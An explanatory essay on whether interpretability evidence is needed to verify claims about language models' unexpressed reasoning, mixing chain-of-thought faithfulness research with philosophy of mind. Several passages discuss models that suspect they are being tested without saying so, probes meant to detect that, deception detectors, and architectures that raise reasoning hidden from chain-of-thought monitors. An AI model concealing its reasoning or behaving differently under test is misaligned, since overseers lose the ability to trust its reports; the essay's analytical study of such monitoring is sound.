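# Whether interpretability evidence is needed to verify claims about AI systems' reasoning

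## What a claim about unexpressed reasoning says

People who build and study AI systems often say that a system reasoned in a way it never wrote down. For example, they may say that it settled on an answer before it began to explain itself, or that it suspected it was being tested. Unexpressed reasoning, in this sense, is computation that helps produce a system's output but does not appear in any text the system writes. Researchers disagree about what could verify such a claim. Behavioural evidence comes from a system's inputs and outputs, including whatever it writes about its own reasoning, while interpretability evidence comes from measuring or altering its internal computation. The dispute mostly concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

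### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs one new token. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers. In a transformer, attention layers move information between token positions and other layers process the information at each position, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The list of numbers that a layer produces is called an activation. The model uses the last activation to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

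The software then adds that token to the text and runs the whole model again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the cycle as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where S(k) is the text after k cycles, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Only the text carries information from one cycle to the next. Real systems do store some activations to save time, but these hold nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.

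This explains why it helps to let a model write before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in 2022 researchers found models did better on simple logic and maths problems when a prompt asked for intermediate steps. It also reports that since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to produce such steps without being asked. The model takes the text of these steps, called the chain of thought, as input at every cycle, so it can spread one long computation over many short ones.

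But the text need not record what happened within a cycle. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. The person might do several sums in their head and write only the result, or use private abbreviations. Similarly, a program for the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, outputs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It uses each number to compute later ones, but the list doesn't show the multiplications and additions. The program could also add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work just as well. These examples show only what is possible. Levy and colleagues also raise the hypothesis that training on vast amounts of human text pushes models towards using words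 in their ordinary meanings.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much computation can happen between one token and the next. They break the computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers and count the operations along the longest chain that passes through no readable text. Operations that can run in parallel do not lengthen the chain. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two rounds because two pairs can be added at the same time. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These figures count operations such as additions and multiplications, and a step of reasoning in the ordinary sense would presumably take a great many of them.

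Most of the depth comes from the number of layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different count and approximate the depth of a standard transformer as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of an activation, S the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, working on 131,072 tokens, would have a depth of 4,920. Doubling the layers doubles that figure, while doubling the text adds only 60.

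If a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps than a model's layers allow, the model has to write something into the text along the way. This limit doesn't force the model to write anything for tasks with short chains.

The ceiling also depends on the design. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once before producing a token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice and so behaves like one with 44. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, and that safety researchers feared other companies would take the technique further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping doesn't necessarily make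 a model deeper than one without it. Sheffield and colleagues point out that two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. Designs that feed activations back in place of tokens would raise the ceiling much more, because their depth grows with every step the model takes without writing a token.

### Content, route and motive

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and tells it to answer in one word. (The question adapts a prompt that Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.) The model outputs "Austin" without writing a chain of thought, so any reasoning it did is unexpressed. An observer might make three quite different claims.

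One claim is about content. It says that the model represented Texas, meaning that a pattern in its activations stood for Texas as it processed the question. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a concept (Texas) from a proposition (that Dallas is in Texas), and both from an attitude to the proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or merely supposing it. Finding Texas in the activations therefore does not show that the model took Dallas to be there. Similarly, if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

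Content claims also concern a particular time. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from stored attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. A model that answers "Texas" when asked where Dallas is has stored that fact. It is a further claim that the fact was active a minute earlier, when the model produced "Austin".

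A route claim is the further claim that the model reached "Austin" through Texas, by working out the state and then its capital. The rival hypothesis is that the model took a shortcut, going straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" because its training text contained so many similar sentences. Texas might still be active in that case without contributing to the answer. The route claim is therefore causal, and the natural way to state it is that replacing Texas with a different state would have changed the answer. This is too simple if both routes operate at once, as Lindsey and colleagues concluded they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the shortcut would have been enough on its own, removing Texas might not change the answer, even though Texas had contributed to it.

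A claim can also be about motive, meaning that the model had a certain goal and that this goal produced the answer. The model might answer "Austin" to inform the user, or because it took the question for a test and was trying to score well, and the route to the answer may be the same in both cases. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes sense of an action and the reason for which someone did it, which must also have caused the action.

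*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that goals are harder to identify in a language model than in an animal, where feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable first guesses. It adds that the best evidence that a person is lying is often an action that contradicts their words, and a model that only converses takes no actions apart from its words. Models that operate software do, so they may give an observer more evidence.

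### Kinds of evidence, and the place of the chain of thought

An investigator can test these claims by varying the input, for example by asking about Oakland instead of Dallas, or stipulating that Dallas is now in California, and seeing whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". The investigator can also ask the model how it got its answer. Both methods yield behavioural evidence. To get interpretability evidence, the investigator can read the model's activations, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from them whether Texas is present. The investigator can also intervene by changing an internal state and observing the effect on the output.

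The chain of thought causes the most confusion here. It is output, and therefore behaviour, but people often treat it as a report of what went on inside the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents monitoring this text as a way to monitor a model's "internal reasoning". In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues report that about a quarter of the papers they surveyed treated chain of thought as an interpretability technique. The count was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among those on autonomous systems.

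Testimony is worth something when the witness had access to the events and describes them in words the listener understands. Neither condition is guaranteed with a language model, as the whiteboard and Catalan numbers examples show. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines what an outside observer can justifiably infer from the text alone, but outsiders often don't have even the text. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw chains of thought, and that when OpenAI released the reasoning behind its solution to a famous geometry problem in 2026, readers got a rewritten summary.

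A chain of thought also differs from a witness's report because it is part of the process that leads to the answer, while the report comes after the event and leaves it unchanged. Even if the model depends completely on the text, the text may still describe the computation badly.

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A model asked afterwards how it arrived at "Austin" will probably write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This explanation is very plausible, and it is faithful if the model took that route, but a model that had used the shortcut could write the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees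 a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation shows how the program reached the prediction.

It follows that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. People who already knew how the model had reached its decision would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and will depart from the real process somewhere. There is no observable record of a model's reasoning to check an explanation against, as Sun notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), so researchers use proxies. They edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, or make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step, or compare the text with internal features. (Some authors use "faithfulness" for something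 else, namely how closely an output sticks to the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers confuse the two.)

### Three senses of "needed"

Someone who says that a claim about unexpressed reasoning needs interpretability evidence may mean that the claim is meaningless without it. On this view, a person who says "the model went through Texas" but cannot name any internal measurement that would count for or against it has not yet said anything definite. This is a thesis about language, so experiments on models could not establish it, though they might make it more or less attractive.

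A more common complaint is that the claim makes sense but nobody can settle it from behaviour, because the behavioural evidence fits two incompatible hypotheses equally well, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. A model that identifies the state first and a model with a large table of shortcuts might both answer "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland. A lot depends on whether "the behavioural evidence" means what someone has collected so far or everything that anyone could collect, since a better question may separate hypotheses that earlier questions could not. Jacovi and Goldberg found that one assumption behind existing tests of faithfulness is that models reason alike exactly when their predictions agree. They don't take a position on whether this is true. If it were, enough behavioural evidence would settle any claim about how a model reached its answer.

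The last sense is prudential. An auditor, meaning someone who checks whether a system is safe to use, may have decent behavioural evidence for a claim and still be unwise to accept it, because a mistake would be serious or because the system may behave differently under test. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes, and believing what a model says about Austin doesn't require inspecting its internals. Pachocki used the word "need" in roughly this sense when Astra came out. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), he told reporters that OpenAI "will need to strengthen" its ability to monitor such models. He named activation monitoring as one possibility, alongside extending chain-of-thought monitoring and getting models to write out more of their reasoning. This is a much weaker claim than saying that only internal evidence is enough.

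Whether interpretability evidence is needed may depend on whether the claim is about content, route or motive. A few well-chosen questions seem enough to establish whether a model has stored the location of Dallas. Whether it used that fact on a particular occasion is a question about causes inside the model, and outputs are only indirect evidence of those. Even internal evidence may not be enough to establish motive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports that none of the experimental designs it tested could show that a deceptive objective was the model's own rather than supplied from outside, even where the experiments gave evidence of a causal mechanism for the deception.

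## The argument that only behaviour can verify claims about a mind

The argument that only behaviour can verify a claim about a mind came out of a philosophical debate about unspoken thoughts, which began long before anyone could record a model's activations. It starts from verificationism, the doctrine that a factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it.

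The doctrine came from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians who met around Moritz Schlick from the early 1920s. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, who attended some of the meetings, explains in his introduction to *Logical Positivism* (1959), an anthology he edited, that the group recognised only two kinds of meaningful statement: statements of logic and mathematics, which are true whatever the world is like, and factual statements, which must be checkable by observation. Schlick's slogan was that the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification.

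The observation only has to be possible. When Ayer published *Language, Truth and Logic* in 1936, nobody had seen the far side of the moon, but people knew what they would see if there were mountains on it, so the claim that there were counted as verifiable. Ayer also distinguished a strong sense of "verifiable", in which experience could establish a statement's truth conclusively, from a weak sense, in which experience could make it probable. He adopted the weak version because the strong one rules out too much, including Newton's law of gravitation, which covers every pair of masses in the universe, more than anyone can observe. Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, made a similar concession the same year in *Testability and Meaning*. He wrote that the original requirement had excluded some good scientific sentences and needed modifying but not abandoning.

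The claim that a model reached "Austin" through the intermediate step "Texas" would fail the strong test, as would most scientific claims. It passes the weak test if any observation could make it more or less likely.

### Translating minds into tests

Carnap had already applied the doctrine to psychology in his 1932 essay "Psychology in Physical Language", which Ayer's anthology reprints. He compared the sentences "This wooden support is very firm" and "Mr. A is now excited". An observer infers from the support's shape and colour that it is firm, using the general rule that such supports usually turn out to be firm. The observer infers from A's face, gestures or even handwriting that he is excited, using a similar rule. Either inference can be wrong, and further tests can correct it.

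According to Carnap, neither the claim that a support is firm nor the claim that a person is excited describes anything hidden behind the physical facts. A firm support has a physical structure that keeps it from bending noticeably under a light load. An excited person's body, especially the central nervous system, is in a state that shows itself in a fast pulse, agitated movements and "vehement and factually unsatisfactory answers to questions". If someone insists that excitement also involves something no test could reveal, Carnap answers that this extra part of the claim has no meaning.

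One objection was that A can tell us how he feels. Carnap replied that we have to understand a statement before we can decide whether to believe it. If bright patterns in the sky happened to spell out a sentence, it would mean no more there than anywhere else, and the same is true of the sounds A makes. Carnap accepted A's word as evidence if A had proved trustworthy and other people could test the statement. By the same reasoning, a model's statement "I suspected this was a test" may be evidence of something, but we need to know what would make it true before we can say what it is evidence of.

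Carl Hempel, a Berlin ally of the Circle, gave the most famous example in 1935. He asked what would verify "Paul has a toothache" and gave a partial list of five conditions: Paul weeps and makes certain gestures; he says "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong; an examination finds a decayed tooth with exposed pulp; his blood pressure, digestion and reaction speed change in certain ways; and certain processes occur in his central nervous system. Hempel held that the statement was an abbreviation for the results of tests like these.

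Gilbert Ryle reached a related view at Oxford by looking at how people ordinarily talk. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he analysed many mental words as names for dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. On this analysis, to call a man vain is to say that he tends to boast, seek praise and sulk when he doesn't get it, not that a hidden episode of vanity precedes each boast. Unlike Carnap, Ryle did not think that statements about minds could be translated into the language of physics.

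Philosophers came to call such views logical behaviourism, the view that statements about minds mean the same as statements about actual and possible behaviour. Ludwig Wittgenstein denied being a behaviourist, though his readers still disagree about whether he was one. He wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that an "inner process" needs outward criteria. A criterion, in his sense, is evidence that counts because of what a word means, while a symptom is evidence that people have learned from experience to rely on. Groaning would be a criterion of pain, and a reading from a brain scanner would be a symptom.

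### The premise about behaviour

Put together, these ideas suggest a short argument:

1. A factual claim has meaning only if some observation could test it.
2. For claims about minds, the only relevant observations are observations of behaviour.
3. So only behaviour can verify claims about minds.

If this argument is sound, a researcher who says that a model suspected a test without saying so is either making a claim about the model's outputs or making no claim at all. But requiring claims to be testable does not justify restricting the evidence to behaviour, because activations are observable too. Anyone with access to the model can record them, and two people who run the same calculation should get nearly the same figures. Even a strict verificationist could hold that activations are the best evidence.

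Carnap and Hempel seem to have accepted internal evidence for claims about a mind. Crawford argues in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* that textbooks are wrong to say they defined mental states in terms of outward behaviour. Hempel's list of evidence that Paul has a toothache includes processes in Paul's nervous system, which physiologists would have to discover because nobody could work them out from the meaning of "toothache". Crawford also quotes Carnap's 1938 remark that a person with strong self-control might suppress every outward sign of anger. Carnap held that anger is no more identical with angry movements than an electric charge is with the attraction it causes.

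Carnap's critics said that physiology was too primitive to identify excitement in the body. He replied that people can refer to a physical state by its effects and fill in the details when they learn them. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they label a pattern of activations "Texas" because it appears when the model processes text about Texas.

The restriction to behaviour therefore needs a defence of its own.

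### Malcolm on dreams

The best defence comes from Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein. He chose dreams, a hard case because a sleeping person does little that could reveal a dream. In *Dreaming*, Malcolm (1959) argued that it makes no sense to treat dreams as activities of the mind during sleep, as Aristotle, Descartes and Freud had all done.

He began with the sentence "I am asleep". To know that a man had used it to describe himself truly, we would have to know that he said it while asleep and was aware of saying it. But anything that showed he was aware of saying it would also show that he was awake. Asking the man afterwards doesn't help either. If he says "I told myself I was asleep", we can accept his report only by assuming that he could already apply the sentence correctly, which is what we were trying to establish.

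Malcolm wrote that, in the basic sense of the word, the criterion for someone having dreamt is that they tell a dream on waking. This view has strange consequences, which he accepted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*, he thought it senseless to ask when during the night a dream took place or how long it lasted. If someone reported a dream of thunder and there really had been thunder outside, Malcolm's answer was that a person who was aware of the thunder had not been fully asleep.

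Malcolm denied that physiology offers a way round this. Sleep researchers had found that dream reports tend to follow periods of rapid eye movement, which suggested that they might use the eye movements to detect dreams that nobody remembers. A later survey, also titled *Dreaming*, summarises Malcolm's argument that researchers could establish and maintain a physiological criterion only by referring to what people said on waking. They chose eye movements because the movements matched the reports. If they then tell a woman who remembers nothing that she must have been dreaming, they have dropped the standard that made eye movements a sign of dreaming. Malcolm concluded that they were using a new concept that merely resembled the old one.

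Detectors for language models can have the same problem. Suppose a developer wants to know when a model suspects that it is being tested. The developer collects 1,000 transcripts, in half of which the model wrote that the situation looked like a test, and trains a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the two halves. On new transcripts of the same kind, the probe's output matches the text in 96% of cases. The developer then runs the probe on 200 transcripts in which the model wrote nothing about tests, and it gives a positive result for 30.

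By Malcolm's reasoning, the 30 results are mistakes, not cases of unexpressed suspicion, because the developer's only standard for labelling the transcripts was what the model wrote. To call them discoveries, the developer would have to let "suspects a test" mean "has this pattern of activations". It may do that, but then it can't claim to have found the same suspicion that the model used to write about.

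The probe might have learned to detect stilted prompts, or that the model is about to produce the word "test", rather than suspicion. Either would have accompanied written suspicion in the original transcripts. In the silent transcripts, each can occur without the others, and the calibration does not show which one the probe detects. Greater accuracy would not help, because a probe that agreed with the text every time could still be detecting stilted prompts.

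The problem is most direct when the labels come from the model's own reports. A developer could instead label each transcript by whether the situation was a test. This would avoid relying on those reports, but the probe would then detect tests, and the developer would still need to establish whether the model took them for tests.

### Putnam's reply

Hilary Putnam answered Malcolm in a 1962 paper, "Dreaming and 'Depth Grammar'". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his main example was multiple sclerosis, which is difficult to diagnose because its symptoms vary and resemble those of other conditions. If researchers found a virus that caused it, then on Malcolm's view, doctors who started testing for the virus would no longer be talking about multiple sclerosis. Putnam thought it obvious that they would be talking about the same disease and would know more about it.

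Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behaviour*, supports this with the history of polio. After scientists found the polio virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had never had polio. It is much more natural to say that "polio" always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms, whatever that turned out to be. Doctors used the symptoms to specify which disease they meant, but the symptoms did not determine who had it. If "polio" had meant the symptoms themselves, an earlier doctor who said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" would have been wrong, since some people had the symptoms without the virus. A doctor who suspected that a textbook case was not really polio would also have been contradicting himself.

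Similarly, "suspects a test" could refer to whatever state normally leads the model to write that it suspects a test. A developer might then find that state even when the model doesn't write this. The developer would start by looking for a state that matches the written reports, but later evidence could show that some of those reports were wrong.

Other instruments have come to be trusted over the evidence first used to check them. People first trusted thermometers because the readings rose when things felt warmer, and now they trust a thermometer over their own skin. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, though its temperature barely changes. People still accept that thermometers measure the same property they had been judging by touch.

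But people came to trust thermometers because they agreed with other instruments and fitted a theory of heat that explained much else. A probe that has only matched a set of labels lacks comparable support. To justify overruling the model's text, the developer would need to show that the pattern explains other things too, such as why the model behaves more cautiously in the 30 silent cases than in the remaining 170. Malcolm's argument seems right about a newly built detector, but wrong to rule out that further evidence could justify trusting it.

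Sleep research has tended to support Putnam's view. In 1981 the psychologist Stephen LaBerge and colleagues reported that people who knew they were dreaming could signal this with eye movements agreed in advance, while recordings showed them to be in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. Malcolm could have said that these people were not asleep in the ordinary sense. But to defend the ordinary concept this way, he would have had to ignore almost everything that distinguishes sleep from waking in the laboratory.

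One can also reject Malcolm's account without making physiology the final authority. Dearden (1971), in *Dreaming*, a thesis on Malcolm's book, starts from all the types of evidence people use for dreams and asks what dreaming must be for all of them to count as evidence of it. Dearden concludes that a dream happens at a particular time, which Malcolm denied. For the suspicious model, this approach would treat its text, conduct and activations as evidence of the same state, and none of them would settle the matter alone.

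### Objections to verificationism itself

Critics have also attacked the requirement of testability, most famously by arguing that the verification principle fails its own test. It is not a truth of logic, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against it. Ayer replied that he meant it as a definition. Carnap treated such rules as proposals about which language to use, to be judged by how useful they are. These replies save the principle from contradiction but make it much weaker, because someone who declines the proposal has not made a mistake. The principle therefore can't prove that talk of hidden reasoning is nonsense. It is still reasonable to ask anyone who says that a model "secretly knew" something what they would expect to observe if it hadn't.

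The principle also proved very difficult to state precisely. Ayer's first version counted a statement as meaningful if it implied some observation when combined with other premises. But any nonsense statement can pass this test. For example, "the Absolute is lazy", combined with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this paper is white", implies that the paper is white. Ayer restricted the extra premises in 1946, but critics soon found ways round the restriction.

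W. V. Quine raised a deeper problem in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), where he argued that we cannot test statements against observation one at a time. For example, the claim that a model suspects a test predicts cautious answers only if we also assume that the model wants to pass and thinks the testers are looking for caution. If the answers are reckless, we can give up either the claim or one of the assumptions.

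A verificationist can accept this and ask only that whole theories be testable. But then no single piece of behaviour defines suspicion, and there is no obvious reason to exclude measurements of the model's internals from the theory. Quine's point applies to those measurements too. A probe's result supports the claim of suspicion only if the labels were good and the probe works on the new transcripts as it did on the old ones. Quine himself thought linguists had no choice but to be behaviourists, and he did not conclude that we should look inside people's heads to find out what they mean.

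### The super-Spartans

Putnam challenged the link between minds and behaviour by imagining a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain. They feel pain as badly as anyone, and if asked they will admit it in a pleasant voice. He then imagined the "X-world", whose inhabitants won't even admit to being in pain. They pretend not to know what pain is, though they may think to themselves that it is unbearable. If this story is consistent, no statement about behaviour follows from "X is in pain" alone, not even one about what people in pain normally do.

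A behaviourist might appeal to dispositions and say that a super-spartan would scream if he stopped caring about the code. Putnam allows that one of them might be converted and start to wince like the rest of us, but he finds it absurd that whether the others feel pain should depend on whether such a convert ever lived. The behaviourist has also explained pain in terms of another mental state, caring about the code, and would have to translate that into behaviour as well.

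The behaviourist might also say that nobody could ever test whether X-worlders feel pain. Putnam answered that we could test it by examining their brains, though not from their behaviour. He admitted that a simple correlation would not be enough. Even if a certain electrical spike accompanies pain in ordinary people, it might have some other cause in X-worlders.

Putnam therefore imagined better evidence. Scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains, and a fairly simple code turns them into coherent English that matches what people say they are thinking. The same code also works on the V-waves of X-worlders. A spike could have almost any cause, but it would be an astonishing coincidence if a simple code turned meaningless waves into sentences about pain. Putnam compared this with how astronomers detect cadmium in the sun from lines in sunlight's spectrum. No one has heated cadmium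 on the sun to check that it produces the same lines there. Astronomers trust the lines because the rest of physics seems to hold on the sun, and nobody has found another likely explanation.

A model that a developer had trained never to mention tests would be something like an X-worlder. It is an easier case in one way, because if the model sometimes writes about tests and sometimes doesn't, a developer can compare the model with itself, since the same weights produced both sets of transcripts. That advantage shrinks if the developer built the detector first and then trained the model not to mention tests, because training changes the weights.

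The case is harder in another way, because Putnam's argument required the code to be simple. Some researchers now decode activations with a second language model trained to describe them in English. Such a decoder could write fluent sentences whether or not they were true of the activations, so fluency alone is not evidence that they are accurate.

Putnam also described how evidence from inside the brain could mislead. Suppose scientists find another signal, the "W-waves", that comes only from X-worlders and decodes into gloating about how the V-waves have fooled the Earthlings. The scientists would then have good reason to doubt their earlier readings. Putnam's rule was that if a creature is in the same state as a person in pain in every respect known to be relevant, we need a reason, such as the W-waves, to suppose that they differ in some unknown respect.

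The story of the X-worlders seems to defeat the claim that mental states are nothing more than behaviour. It does not count against Carnap, who had allowed for suppressed anger decades earlier and was willing to look at the nervous system. It also does not show that any actual model is like the X-worlders.

### Inferring what is inside

Chihara and Fodor (1965), in *Operationalism and ordinary language*, argued that we can learn about mental states without defining them by behaviour, because we infer them as part of the best explanation of what people do. They directed this argument against Wittgenstein, whom they read as a logical behaviourist. In their view, we can treat groaning as evidence of pain without a rule of language connecting the two. Astronomers similarly need no rule about the meaning of "cadmium" to find it in the sun. The inference to pain is justified if pain, along with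 many other states, explains people's conduct better than the alternatives do.

This counts against excluding internal evidence, since recordings from a brain or a model are further data for a theory to explain. It also counts against the view that behaviour proves nothing about the inside. If inner suspicion explains a model's answers much better than any rival explanation does, we have good reason to believe the suspicion exists before anyone examines the model's internals. It is harder to know which explanation to believe when two fit the behaviour equally well.

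A follower of Wittgenstein can still ask what the hypothesis means. Suppose a pattern of activations perfectly explains a model's caution. We would presumably call the pattern suspicion, rather than alarm or a dislike of oddly worded questions, because of how it connects to what the model encounters, writes and does. Something outward does seem necessary to attach the word to the pattern, even if it doesn't settle each case. Chihara and Fodor's criticism does not refute this part of Wittgenstein's remark about outward criteria.

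### Dennett's milder position

Daniel Dennett dropped the theory of meaning but kept what he could of the behaviourist outlook. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and earlier essays, he described how to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. In his view, if this strategy works reliably across a wide range of circumstances, the system really does have those beliefs and desires, and they don't depend on any further fact about what is inside it.

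In one of Dennett's examples, the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because it helped opponents predict the program's play, but nothing in the program stated that goal, which emerged from rules about other things. On Dennett's view the description was still true. An investigator who declared it false because the code contained no sentence about the queen would have misunderstood what kind of claim it was.

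This position makes a system's whole pattern of behaviour, actual and possible, the standard for whether it believes something. It is milder than logical behaviourism because it doesn't translate each belief into a set of actions, and the same action can fit many different beliefs. It also leaves plenty for researchers to discover about how a system produces the pattern. Critics reply that a machine could meet the standard by looking up every response in a giant table, as in an example of Ned Block's.

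Dennett also argued that some questions about inner events have no answer. Like Malcolm, he doubted the usual picture of dreams, suggesting that a dream might be put together unconsciously and become available to memory only on waking. His best-known argument, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), concerns a man who watches a woman without glasses run past and a moment later sincerely remembers her wearing glasses. He may have seen her correctly before his memory changed, or his brain may have added the glasses before he was conscious of her at all. Dennett held that when the interval is short enough, both accounts imply that the man would say the same things and that his brain did the same things at each moment. They differ only in where they place the line between experience and memory, and he thought that nothing in the brain marks such a line.

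Some questions about language models may be like this. Suppose recordings show the answer "Austin" becoming steadily more probable between the model's twentieth and fortieth layers. Two researchers could agree on every number and still argue about the layer at which the model "made up its mind". Dennett would have dismissed that argument. He would not have had the same reason to dismiss the question of whether the model used an intermediate representation of Texas to reach "Austin", because yes and no imply different causes for the answer.

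## The argument that identical behaviour can hide different reasoning

The giant table that critics raised against Dennett is the best-known example of a system that could match a thinking person's answers without thinking. It comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), in which the American philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He called this view psychologism.

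### Block's lookup machine

Block argued against a definition of intelligence (the ability to think or reason at all) based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. This definition depends too much on the judge. Some judges might reject a thinking machine because of its machine-like style, and others are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

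Block therefore improved the definition before attacking it. He removed the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could say without circularity what makes a reply sensible. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, since an intelligent person might be paralysed or choose to act stupid. On the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. Cases like Putnam's super-spartans don't refute it, because people who hide their intelligence still have that capacity. It is also hard to imagine an unintelligent system that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

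Block then described such a machine. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which the second party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine only looks up conversations in this list and copies sentences from them. When someone types a sentence, A, it finds the conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, it finds those that start with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

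This machine can reply sensibly to anything that anyone types within the hour, so it meets the definition. Yet Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The man's games are brilliant but are not evidence of his intelligence. Block added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be equally simple.

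Under this argument, a system can be intelligent without working the way people do. Block imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. By the same standard, finding that a language model does arithmetic in an unfamiliar way would not show that it fails to reason.

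One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, assumed 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so it fails if it is logically possible for an unintelligent system to satisfy it. Dennett suggested amending the definition so that the system must also avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that Dennett had conceded his point, because the amendment is a condition on what happens inside the system.

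Critics could also object that the machine cannot reply in the sixty-first minute. Block answered that the programmers could have prepared it for a conversation of any given length, and that people couldn't keep up a conversation for 500 years either. An opponent might say that people could go on forever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. But this appeals to memory and motivation, the inner mechanisms that a behaviourist wanted to leave out.

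These replies defend Block's claim about the concept of intelligence. They are less relevant to finding out how an actual system works, because anyone who suspects that a system is a lookup table built for a one-hour conversation can keep talking for two hours. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

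An investigator can sometimes rule out a lookup table because it would be too large to store. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers. A model with a trillion parameters has no room for a separate answer to each pair, so if it correctly adds a large random sample of them, it must have some method that works for many sums. This inference relies on one fact about the inside of the model, its storage capacity, but doesn't require reading its activations. It does not work when there are few possible questions. With fifty states and a hundred cities in each, there are 5,000 questions like the one about Dallas, and a large model could easily store that many answers.

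### Fitting a rule and following it

Ruling out a table does not show which method a system uses. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, raised this problem about grammar a decade before Block's paper. He imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammar books, one in the style of the Latin grammarians and the other more streamlined. Both sets of rules allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike.

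Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech because they describe it correctly, just as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone without guiding it. Quine counted a rule as guiding someone only if that person knows it and can state it, so each set guides only the boys who learnt it.

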